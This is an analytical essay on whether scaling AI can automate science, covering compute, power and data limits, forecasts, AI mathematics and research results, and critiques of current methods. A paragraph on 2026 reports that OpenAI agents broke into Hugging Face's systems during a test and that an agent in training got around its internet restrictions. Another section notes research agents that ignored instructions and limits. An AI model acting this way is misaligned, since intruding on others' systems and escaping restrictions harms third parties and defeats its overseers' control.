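Latency, the delay in passing data through a large network of chips, limits how many training steps fit into a few months. Power is the tightest constraint, and on that basis "Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?" concludes that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is feasible by the end of the decade.

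That is 400 times the compute of Grok 4. At fivefold growth a year, it takes

log(400) / log(5) ≈ 3.7 years

from July 2025, which gives early 2029. The data that Astral Codex Ten cites put growth in compute, without algorithms, at only 3.6 times a year. At that rate the step takes 4.7 years and ends in early 2030.

The power requirement is easy to check roughly. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP that lasts six months needs about 1.3 × 10²² useful operations a second. An H100, Nvidia's standard AI chip of 2023, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second but might reach only 40% of that in training, so the run would need 32 million of them. With cooling and other equipment, each draws about 1.4 kilowatts. The total is 45 gigawatts, roughly the output of 45 large nuclear reactors. Newer chips do more work per watt, and Epoch AI's later study with the Electric Power Research Institute, *Scaling Intelligence*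 (2025), projects that the largest training runs of 2030 will draw 4–16 gigawatts.

The largest AI data centre that Epoch AI listed in September 2026, xAI's Colossus 2, has a capacity of about 0.95 gigawatts. By the same calculation, even with H100s, that site could complete a training run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in six months, eight times the compute used to train Grok 4. Fivefold annual growth would have brought the largest runs to about that size by then, so a lack of power had not yet slowed the growth. Reaching several gigawatts by 2030 will be harder, because power lines and gas turbines often take years to order and install.

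Money may become the tighter limit. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, describes record spending on computing and infrastructure. According to Tom's Hardware (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, the four companies plan to invest 77% more than the year before. That covers all their infrastructure, most of which will serve customers or run experiments instead of training one model. Still, Cotra's ceiling for a single training run is 1% of American GDP, or about $300 billion, and companies now spend enough in total to make that sum imaginable.

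Investment can't keep growing this fast. If it kept rising by 77% a year, the four companies would spend about $7 trillion in 2030, nearly a quarter of today's American GDP, and their revenue would have to grow at a similar pace to pay for it. Planned spending is therefore strong evidence that compute will keep growing through 2027, but weak evidence about its growth in 2030.

### Would 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP be enough?

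The estimate of supply can now be set against Cotra's estimates of need. Her anchors count compute at the efficiency of 2020, so later algorithmic progress has to come in as a multiplier. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year for ten years, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030 would be worth

2 × 10²⁹ × 3¹⁰ ≈ 1.2 × 10³⁴ FLOP

in the terms of 2020. This is above the medians of the lifetime, short-horizon and genome anchors, which together have 35% of her weight, and a little below the median of the medium-horizon anchor. At Cotra's own rate of algorithmic progress, the same run would be worth only 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP and would exceed the median of the lifetime anchor alone, which has 5%.

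In her framework, the scale that companies could plausibly reach by 2030 might be enough, but only if algorithms keep improving much faster than she assumed. This weakens the claim that scaling alone will be enough. The gain of nearly 60,000-fold from algorithms would be larger than the increase in compute from GPT-4, at roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, to the 2030 limit. Gundlach and colleagues found that much algorithmic progress appears only at large scale, which makes the effects of algorithms and compute hard to separate and suggests that algorithmic gains would shrink if compute stopped growing.

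### The stock of text

*Will We Run Out of Data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024) estimates that people have published the equivalent of about 300 trillion tokens of usable text, after adjusting for quality and for training on the same text several times. The true figure could be three times higher or lower. The paper projects that developers will have used all of it by some point between 2026 and 2032.

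Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter shows what this stock allows. With *D* = 300 trillion, *N* is 15 trillion, and the compute is

6 × (1.5 × 10¹³) × (3 × 10¹⁴) = 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP

At fivefold growth from Grok 4, a developer would reach this around the start of 2028. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP at the same ratio would need about 800 trillion tokens. If developers pretrained only on public text, they would therefore run short of it before they reached the limit on power.

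Developers can train on images, audio and video as well as text. Epoch AI's limit from data is as high as 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP because it includes them, although nobody knows how much video helps a model with chemistry. Developers can also put more compute into a larger model, though they get less benefit from it. Models can write text for other models to learn from, but Stanford HAI finds that this synthetic data still isn't replacing real data in pretraining. It works better in reinforcement learning, where a program can check the model's answers and discard the bad ones.

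Past estimates of the stock of public text were too low. In a comment on Cotra's 2022 update, a reader cited Nostalgebraist's figure of 3.2 trillion tokens available for pretraining. Two years later, Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion. This is a reason to doubt any exact date for running out of text, but not to doubt that it will run out, since the stock grows far more slowly than training runs do.

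### Why GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5

Training compute doesn't rise with every release. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, Epoch AI (2025) concluded that OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. OpenAI had found that reinforcement learning for reasoning improved models more per dollar than a larger pretraining run. It could do this training quickly on a smaller model, which was also cheaper to run for hundreds of millions of users. Scaling up reinforcement learning on a model the size of GPT-4.5 would have taken more chips and more time, while competitors were releasing new models every few months.

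This may mean that pretraining had stopped producing worthwhile gains, or that developers were temporarily favoring a newer method while it still needed little compute. Epoch AI took the second view and expected the next generation to use more compute again. Outsiders can't easily check, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts or dataset sizes for several of their largest systems, according to Stanford HAI. Independent estimates of training compute have kept rising, while the parameter counts that developers do report have stayed near one trillion for three years.

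### Constraints and pauses in 2026

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), based at Stanford, asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, summarises the panel's November 2026 report. The panel credits scaling with the main advances in generative AI since 2021, but finds that it is now "running into data and compute constraints", which is shifting the frontier towards reasoning and inference compute.

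Stanford HAI's 2026 report concludes that AI capability "is not plateauing" and is accelerating. This and the AI100 panel's finding can both be right, because the panel describes what developers are scaling and the report describes how well the resulting systems perform. If pretraining reaches its limits but reinforcement learning and inference compute make up the difference, performance can still improve faster for a while. The AI100 finding is therefore a serious problem for scaling "current methods" if that means only larger pretraining runs, but a smaller one if it also includes reinforcement learning and inference compute. The panel expects the next five years to be as surprising as the last five if the pace continues.

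In 2026 developers also held back training that they had the compute to do. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic reported pausing its riskier training environments for several weeks in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September, after an agent in training got around its internet restrictions, OpenAI announced a broader pause in training and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

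Short pauses hardly affect total compute. When compute grows fivefold each year, two weeks of growth is about 6%, and companies keep building data centres in the meantime. A company that waits six months may restart with more chips than it had before. But these pauses affected reinforcement learning and tool use, the parts of training that make long tasks possible. If each large increase in what agents can do requires new safeguards first, safety work could limit the speed of progress instead of chips or electricity. None of the forecasts from 2020 treated safety work as a limit.

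### What drives the current forecasts

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects rapid progress, relies heavily on time horizons. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) puts their doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. Astral Codex Ten reports the group's guess that AI will seriously speed up its own development once it can handle tasks that take a few weeks to a few months. If that means 120 to 500 hours, a straight extrapolation from 16 hours reaches it between March and December 2027. This is not the group's full forecast, and Alexander warns that the horizon the group has in mind may not match METR's scale. The dates also depend heavily on the doubling time, since one of seven months would move the later date to early 2029.

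*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports much later dates, based on surveys of experts and of superforecasters, who are people with strong forecasting records. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If AGI does arrive by then, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Together, the experts' two figures imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

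The definition explains much of this gap. The institute's AGI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, so one occupation that is hard to automate is enough to delay it. A system could do most scientific work long before meeting that standard. The panel may also be too cautious, since the institute says elsewhere that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

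Ord accepts that progress has been fast but expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to a 2026 discussion of his essays on the Effective Altruism Forum. His forecast depends on his argument that the easy gains from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning are running out. Epoch AI's index showed no sign of a slowdown by June 2026, which counts against his timing. But the limit on spending supports his reasoning, because investment can't grow by 77% a year for much longer. If horizons kept doubling every four months after investment growth slowed, better algorithms, perhaps developed with AI's help, would have replaced compute as the main source of progress.

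## What AI systems have done in scientific research so far

Benchmarks and time horizons are indirect evidence about whether AI could automate research. Direct evidence comes from AI systems' work on real research questions, which by late 2026 included some that nobody had answered.

A research project has roughly six stages: choosing a question, forming a hypothesis, designing a test, carrying it out, analysing the result and judging its worth. Most announcements of AI discoveries concern only one or two of these stages. Suppose an engineer asks why a battery loses power in the cold. She suspects that the liquid inside thickens, so she designs a test comparing two liquids at several temperatures and runs it. She then checks whether the difference is larger than chance would produce, and decides whether the answer is new and useful enough to publish. In mathematics, the hypothesis is a conjecture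 or an idea for a proof, and writing out the proof replaces the experiment.

### Mathematics

Epoch AI's FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level math problems. The best AI system solved about 5% of them when the set launched in July 2025. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems in September 2026, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning too easy to tell the best models apart. People chose the problems and already knew the answers, so the score is mainly evidence about how well AI can solve problems it is given.

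Open problems are a better test of research. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a claim by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points on a plane can be one unit apart. Quanta Magazine reports that the solution used a branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem before, and that related techniques solved other important problems within days. So the model found a promising idea as well as working out the details. In July the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about when a system of polynomials can be reversed, and said he had found it using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

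Not every such claim has held up. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had only found published solutions that Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing the problems, had missed. The results in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, were much stronger and came with proofs in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. SiliconANGLE (2026) points out that a mathematician still has to confirm that the Lean statement matches the original problem and decide whether the result matters. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting of the ten results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly.

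The mathematician Terence Tao objects to treating announced successes as a measure of ability. Companies seldom disclose their failures, their costs or how much help people gave, and part of a solution may already be in the literature. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) tried to measure ability under fixed conditions in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Bloom chose 68 conjectures, all still open in August 2026, that he considered especially difficult and interesting. Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with $300 of compute, 72 hours and no human guidance or internet access. It had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, and a separate program checked that it had proved exactly the right statement.

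GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and four other models solved none. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) also describes less systematic attempts with larger budgets, which brought Astra's total to five:

| Problem number | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
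| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Each successful attempt was cheap, but nobody knew in advance which problems Astra could solve. The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 per solved problem, and 172 of them were on problems Astra did not solve.

These scores may understate Astra's mathematical ability, because writing a proof in Lean can take much more work than finding it. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture was 18 pages long, while the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the proof relied on. A project called First Proof instead has human experts grade written proofs without knowing who or what produced them. Mathematicians contribute the problems, which they have solved but not published. In the second round, four AI systems made 39 submissions, and seven of the ten problems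 received at least one passing grade.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. If each group answered one problem, the success rate would be about 9%. But OpenAI hasn't listed the problems the model failed to solve, so outsiders can't tell how hard they were.

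The release did help solve problems that outsiders had chosen. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of Bloom's 68 conjectures, many through these manuscripts, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a large increase on Astra's five. OpenAI put the average compute per result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time, but that average doesn't show how much compute OpenAI used on the hardest problems or on failed attempts.

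About 42% of the main results have Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The rest depend on human checking, which had barely begun when OpenAI published them. The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others to repair proofs, correct statements or clarify assumptions, according to Retraction Watch. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told Scientific American that he expected most of the results to be right or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

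Correct proofs may still be hard to use. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems. He found it unintelligible and said that if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin". Others were more impressed, including Michael Douglas of Harvard, who called the release the start of a new era.

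Some of the questions were very specific or went against what experts believed, and several mathematicians suggested that the model, rather than anyone at OpenAI, had posed them. OpenAI did not answer Scientific American's question about this. If the mathematicians are right, the manuscripts are evidence about the first stage of research, choosing a question. But a model that can pose thousands of questions and publish the ones it answers hasn't shown that it can pick out one worth years of work.

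People may also have supplied some of the ideas. In September OpenAI claimed to have solved a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. The model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Alpöge and another mathematician, Tristan Buckmaster, had been working on the same problem and alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied this. A Lean proof can't settle the dispute, because it shows only that an argument is valid, not where it came from.

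### AI research

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It uses the term for a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the system's successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed human intervention. Eleven days later, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, though people still supervise that work.

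Both companies measured their own systems on work that outsiders can't inspect, and Anthropic used its own models for the ratings. The rise from 1% to 26% in six months is too large to dismiss, but it measures a share of the work, which can differ from the share of the value, as the example of the laboratory with eight tasks showed. The claims are most believable for work with a clear number to improve. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that recent models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but often fail at complex debugging.

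In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 the central question from each of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers were not yet public, so the agent couldn't have memorised their findings or looked them up. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike its training data. The agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model, graphics processors for experiments and full access to the web. The original researchers then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

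The agents reviewed the literature and did all the engineering, which included repairing broken computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. Nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. But the original researchers rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

The agents' early hypotheses were reasonable and resembled the researchers' own first ideas. But the agents tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and gave up too soon when the results were poor. The agent studying personas had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours, with 110 hours left, and then wrote a paper arguing that no method of that kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

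The agents also had access to AI reviewers. The one built into the set-up never recommended accepting a draft, and it raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. The AI reviews are therefore only weak evidence that AI is better at judging research than at doing it.

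Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that some of their core team were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, and most of the failures recurred. They could not test Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic had limited its abilities in advanced AI research. The results are therefore good evidence about mid-2026 agents on a hard kind of project, but not about the strongest models of late 2026 or about how much AI helps when researchers remain involved.

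AI Scientist-v2, from the company Sakana AI, attempts the whole research process, from generating an idea to running experiments and writing the paper. In 2025 its developers submitted three of its manuscripts to a workshop at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, where reviewers didn't know who had written them. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the team withdrew it by prior agreement. This one-in-three rate is the closest thing to an accuracy figure for the system, though a high review score doesn't establish that a paper's findings are correct.

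Luck may also have played a part. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected by a second committee. Suppose that a mediocre paper has a 30% chance of passing a given review. The chance that at least one of three such papers passes is

1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%

### Laboratory science

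Evidence from laboratories is much more limited. Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory work, some with help from language models. Of those with help, 5.2% completed the work, compared with 6.6% of those without. These percentages match four people out of 77 and five out of 76, so the difference could easily be due to chance, and the trial could have missed a moderate effect in either direction. The result is evidence against the idea that models from mid-2025 could make most novices competent at laboratory work. It provides little evidence about trained scientists, who already have the manual skills, or about newer models.

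In September 2026, Reuters reported Anthropic's announcement that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. According to *The New York Times* in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, a group in Copenhagen then said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. If the group's account is right, people had chosen the question and done much of the work before Claude contributed. The case may still show that AI is useful for interpreting biological data, but it is poor evidence that AI can make such a discovery on its own.

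### Which stages have strong evidence

Placing these results on the list of six stages shows how uneven the evidence is.

| Stage | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | OpenAI's model may have posed some of the problems it solved | Very weak |
| Forming a hypothesis | Unexpected method for the unit distance conjecture; sensible first ideas in Kirgis and colleagues' experiments | Moderate |
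| Designing the test | Agents chose small or artificial datasets | Weak, mostly negative |
| Carrying it out | Lean proofs of open problems; hundreds of experiments run without help | Strong in mathematics and software, weak in laboratories |
| Analysing the result | An agent caught an error in its own statistics, but drew far too broad a conclusion | Mixed |
| Judging its worth | AI reviewers rejected two bad papers | Weak |

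Whether a computer can check the work explains much of this pattern, because reinforcement learning and repeated attempts both work best with automatic checks. There is no automatic way to check whether a dataset suits a question. The speed and cost of checking also matter. An experiment can show whether a predicted material has the right properties, but each test may take weeks, far longer than a check in Lean, and use expensive equipment.

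A check on the final result can also improve the stages before it. A model that chooses good approaches to a conjecture finishes more proofs, so rewarding finished proofs in training can improve its choice of approach, even though nobody has a program that scores how promising an approach is. This may be why models' hypotheses in mathematics look better than they would if models could learn only what a computer can check directly. Rewarding finished proofs doesn't help a model choose the question, because valid proofs of dull and important theorems pass the same check.

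AI agents have also failed to meet requirements that a program could have checked. Kirgis and colleagues' agents exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, ignored instructions about how long to explore and left over half of their credit unspent. The agents acknowledged some of the rules early on but lost track of them over several days of work, which suggests that long projects are difficult for them even when the requirements are clear. Better training or agent software might fix such failures without any new way to measure research judgement.

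### Does AI already speed up its own development?

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". Loosely defined, recursive self-improvement means AI helping to build better AI, which is clearly happening, since models write much of the laboratories' code. It is disputed whether this help is enough to keep progress accelerating even if companies stopped adding researchers and computers.

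Cunningham and colleagues give a condition for this. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. The loop sustains an acceleration if the product of its three strengths exceeds one:

(return to research) × (research effort gained from capability) × (capability gained from better algorithms) > 1

Each term compares proportional changes. The return to research is about 1, because research inputs and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year. The last term uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, and its value is 6.5 because one extra point on the index takes about 15% more effective compute. The middle term therefore has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point has to make AI research about 15% more productive.

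They estimate the actual gain from Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model of February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI for engineers. In 2026 Anthropic's own engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is

4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

or 9% per point, which is too little. A gain of 15% per point would have made them more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues also think that the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and that even an accurate figure would overstate the effect on research, since research needs computers for experiments as well as people.

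In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the technology writer Naam (2026) estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He argues that the laboratories' impressive figures obscure sharply diminishing returns, and he reads OpenAI's own results on real research tasks as flat. His estimate looks much more pessimistic than Cunningham and colleagues', but assuming a smaller productivity gain is enough to produce it. METR's survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A gain of 1.4 times over the same 16 points is only 2.1% per point, about a seventh of what the loop needs to sustain itself.

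Different assumptions could reverse the result. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, instead of three. With their other assumptions unchanged, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to roughly 7% per point, so the fourfold gain would exceed it. But research inputs may also have grown faster than they assumed, which would lower the return and raise the threshold again. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

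The steady rise in Epoch AI's index since late 2024 fits the view that the loop was not yet sustaining itself, because companies needed rapidly growing inputs to keep up that pace. But the loop may be getting stronger. Anthropic compared its models' decisions in AI research with those of human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview's choice was better 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the 2025 models. This is one of the few measurements of research judgement, although it too comes from the company that built the model.

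Even a self-sustaining loop might stall. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI reduced that process's compute to zero, training would still need half as much compute as before, for the same reason that unautomated work limits the speed-up in the bottleneck formula. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work that is easy to check, such as making models run faster, and less with designing new architectures.

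They also think that, in the near term, progress is more likely to accelerate in such narrow skills than across all skills. AI could then improve rapidly at programming, mathematics and computational chemistry while fields that depend on slow experiments saw much less change. Laboratories could test how strong the loop is by giving a newer model to randomly chosen research teams and comparing their progress with that of teams still using the old one.

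## Arguments that current methods lack something essential

A critic can accept all of this progress, including the proofs of open problems, and still expect that scaling won't automate science. Critics of the argument's last premise say current methods may lack five things: the ability to learn from little data and on the job, a model of the world, first-hand experience, a way to handle new tasks, and explicit rules. Each claim implies predictions, and results from 2025 and 2026 help test most of them.

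### Learning from little and on the job

Florida requires learner drivers to log 50 hours of supervised practice. Transformer compares this with the software in Waymo's driverless cars, which has covered more than 200 million miles on the road and billions more in simulation. Reading shows a similar gap. Cotra estimated that GPT-3 had processed about a hundred lifetimes' worth of text, and Llama 3 70B trained on about 50 times as many tokens, which makes 5,000 lifetimes. The objection combines this gap with the fact that models stop learning once developers release them:

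1. Research means learning from a few observations and getting better at a job over months or years.
2. Current models need far more examples than people do, and their parameters stop changing when training ends.
3. More scale will remove neither weakness.

Therefore scaling will not automate most research.

Ilya Sutskever is the best-known defender of the claim about scale. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025), an interview with the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that an age of research ran from 2012 to 2020, followed by an "age of scaling" that has now given way to a second age of research. Scaling was a low-risk investment for companies because more data and compute reliably produced a better model. But the data for pretraining is finite, and he thinks another hundredfold increase in scale would make models different without transforming everything.

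Ilya Sutskever says that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and compares them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours. He thinks another student, who practises for only 100 hours and also does very well, will probably have the better career. Developers train models on every contest problem they can find, plus variations on them, so in his view it isn't surprising when a model that wins contests fixes one bug by introducing another and then brings back the first.

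Evolution might explain why people need so few examples, and Sutskever accepts this for vision and movement. But people also learn mathematics and programming quickly, and both are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. He infers that people have a better way of learning, which a machine could copy. He says he has ideas about how it works but won't discuss them, so outsiders can't judge that part of his case.

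Patel stresses that language models don't learn on the job. *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025) compares teaching a model to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one attempt. After a student's first mistake, the teacher sends them away and writes instructions for the next, who has to play from the notes alone. Patel argues that no set of notes would be good enough. He had spent over a hundred hours building tools for his podcast with language models. Halfway through an essay, a model would start to make good suggestions, but it lost what it had learned about his style when the session ended. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave Patel a similar reason in October 2025 for thinking that AGI was a decade away, though he called the problems "tractable".

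If the objection is right, a model should be about as good at a job after six months as on its first day, and developers should have to train it separately for each kind of work. This is mostly what has happened. *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* quotes Patel's observation that an industry sells environments where models practice using web browsers and spreadsheets.

The best reply to the complaint that models need far more examples than people do is that pretraining takes the place of evolution and childhood as well as study. The amount of data a trained model needs for each new task matters more to a scientist, and it can be very little, because a model can learn from the text in its context window. Sutskever agrees that pretraining resembles both evolution and childhood, but argues that a 15-year-old who has seen a tiny fraction of the data still avoids mistakes that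 models make.

Memory outside the model helps agents learn on the job. *Learning on the Job* (2026) gave agents with fixed parameters a store of lessons from feedback on earlier work. In four attempts at each of 23 of its tasks, Mistral Large succeeded 2 times out of 92 without the store and 22 times with it. Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, improved from 13 successes to 19. Stored lessons can therefore make a large difference, but both agents still failed in most attempts.

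Changing the parameters themselves is harder. When gradient descent adjusts a network to fit new examples, it overwrites values that older skills relied on. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and *CLaaS* (2026) cites evidence that it gets worse as language models grow, which supports the third premise. The usual remedy is rehearsal, which mixes old examples with the new ones. *CLaaS* stores a model's experiences from use and trains on them repeatedly, and *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) cites a method that times rehearsals by a forgetting curve.

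*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) shows how basic the remaining problems are. It trained Qwen3 models on 20 facts, one after another. The models could recite a new fact easily but had more trouble using it to answer other questions. Training on varied examples of a fact worked better than repetition. When a model no longer answered correctly about an earlier fact, it sometimes still gave the right answer a raised probability, so the fact was not always completely lost. But the test covered only 20 facts, while a chemist picks up thousands of small lessons in a year.

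Keeping parameters fixed also has a practical benefit. Before a company relies on a model, people test it for accuracy, safety and compatibility with other software. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of updating a model in use is that these tests no longer apply to it. A laboratory that needs reproducible results might prefer a model that doesn't change.

The objection is accurate for the systems of 2026, but nobody has shown that the weakness is permanent. Patel gives even odds that by 2032 AI will learn any office job as easily as a person does. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, is less sceptical than Patel on many of these points. How much the weakness matters for science depends on how well AI systems can use notes in place of memory.

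### A model of the world

Yann LeCun argues that a system trained to predict text will plan badly, however large it is, because it will lack a good enough model of how the world works. Planning an experiment requires such a model to predict what each action will lead to. People build theirs largely by watching and handling things, and much of what they learn that way never gets written down.

LeCun has also argued that errors accumulate. If each step of an answer has a 1% chance of going irrecoverably wrong, the chance of 100 good steps in a row is

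0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

and the chance of 1,000 is about 0.004%. The formula is right, but its assumption is wrong for agents, which can see the result of a step and correct it. Agents now finish software tasks that take many hundreds of steps.

His alternative is JEPA, which predicts a compressed description of its input. Let *x* be the part of a video that the system has seen and *y* the part that comes next. A network *E*, the encoder, turns each part into a list of numbers, and another network *P* tries to predict the second list from the first:

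loss = distance between P(E(x)) and E(y)

The system doesn't have to predict the position of each leaf on a windy day if the encoder omits the leaves. But the encoder could also bring the loss to zero by producing the same list of numbers for every video, and it would then have learned nothing. Training therefore needs another rule that keeps the lists different from one another.

LeCun pairs a world model with a system that acts and learns from the consequences. An agent with a good world model could simulate actions before choosing one, so it would need fewer real attempts. His company, AMI Labs, hopes to extend this method to abstract goals such as entering a new market. The publication Transformer reports that it currently works only for fairly short and specific tasks.

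If the objection is right, a language model should struggle to work out how an unfamiliar environment behaves. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions, count against this. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra kept compact notes on the state of each game, such as "P=(24,20), empty, facing west", and on what each control did. When it could also run code, it wrote small programs for each game. In a maze with guards, one program found routes, another predicted the patrols, and another compared those predictions with what happened.

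Those programs predict the results of actions, which LeCun says current methods can't do. His claim is therefore too strong for small worlds that a model can describe in symbols, at least once reinforcement learning has followed pretraining. But each game has fixed rules and is a grid of coloured squares that the harness passes to the model as text. A biologist has to notice that a cell culture looks slightly cloudy, or that a pump sounds wrong. The objection is still plausible for that kind of work, which took up 45% of the hours in the laboratory with eight tasks. The large companies aren't ignoring the objection either, since Google DeepMind is building its own world models.

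### Learning from experience

AlphaGo learned partly from human games. Its successor of 2017, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself and beat it easily. David Silver, who led both projects, and Richard Sutton draw a general lesson in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025):

1. Human data contains what people already know.
2. To find out something new, a system has to try things and learn from the results.
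3. Language models learn mostly from human data.

Therefore they will not get far beyond human knowledge unless learning from experience takes over.

Language models have since produced mathematics that was new to everyone, including the disproof of the unit distance conjecture. This doesn't refute Silver and Sutton, because the models behind such results also learn by RL. One of their own examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that started from about 100,000 human proofs and then generated 100 million more by trial and error with a proof checker. The dispute is therefore about how far RL on language models already meets their demand. They describe four features of an agent that learns from experience:

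| Feature | RL on language models in 2026 |
|---|---|
| One continuous stream of experience, over months or years | Mostly missing: training consists of separate tasks, and learning stops on release |
| Actions and observations in the real world | Present for software, rare in laboratories |
| Rewards from the environment instead of human opinion | Present for proofs and programs, often missing elsewhere |
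| Reasoning based on experience instead of human examples | Partly present: it starts from human text, and RL then changes it |

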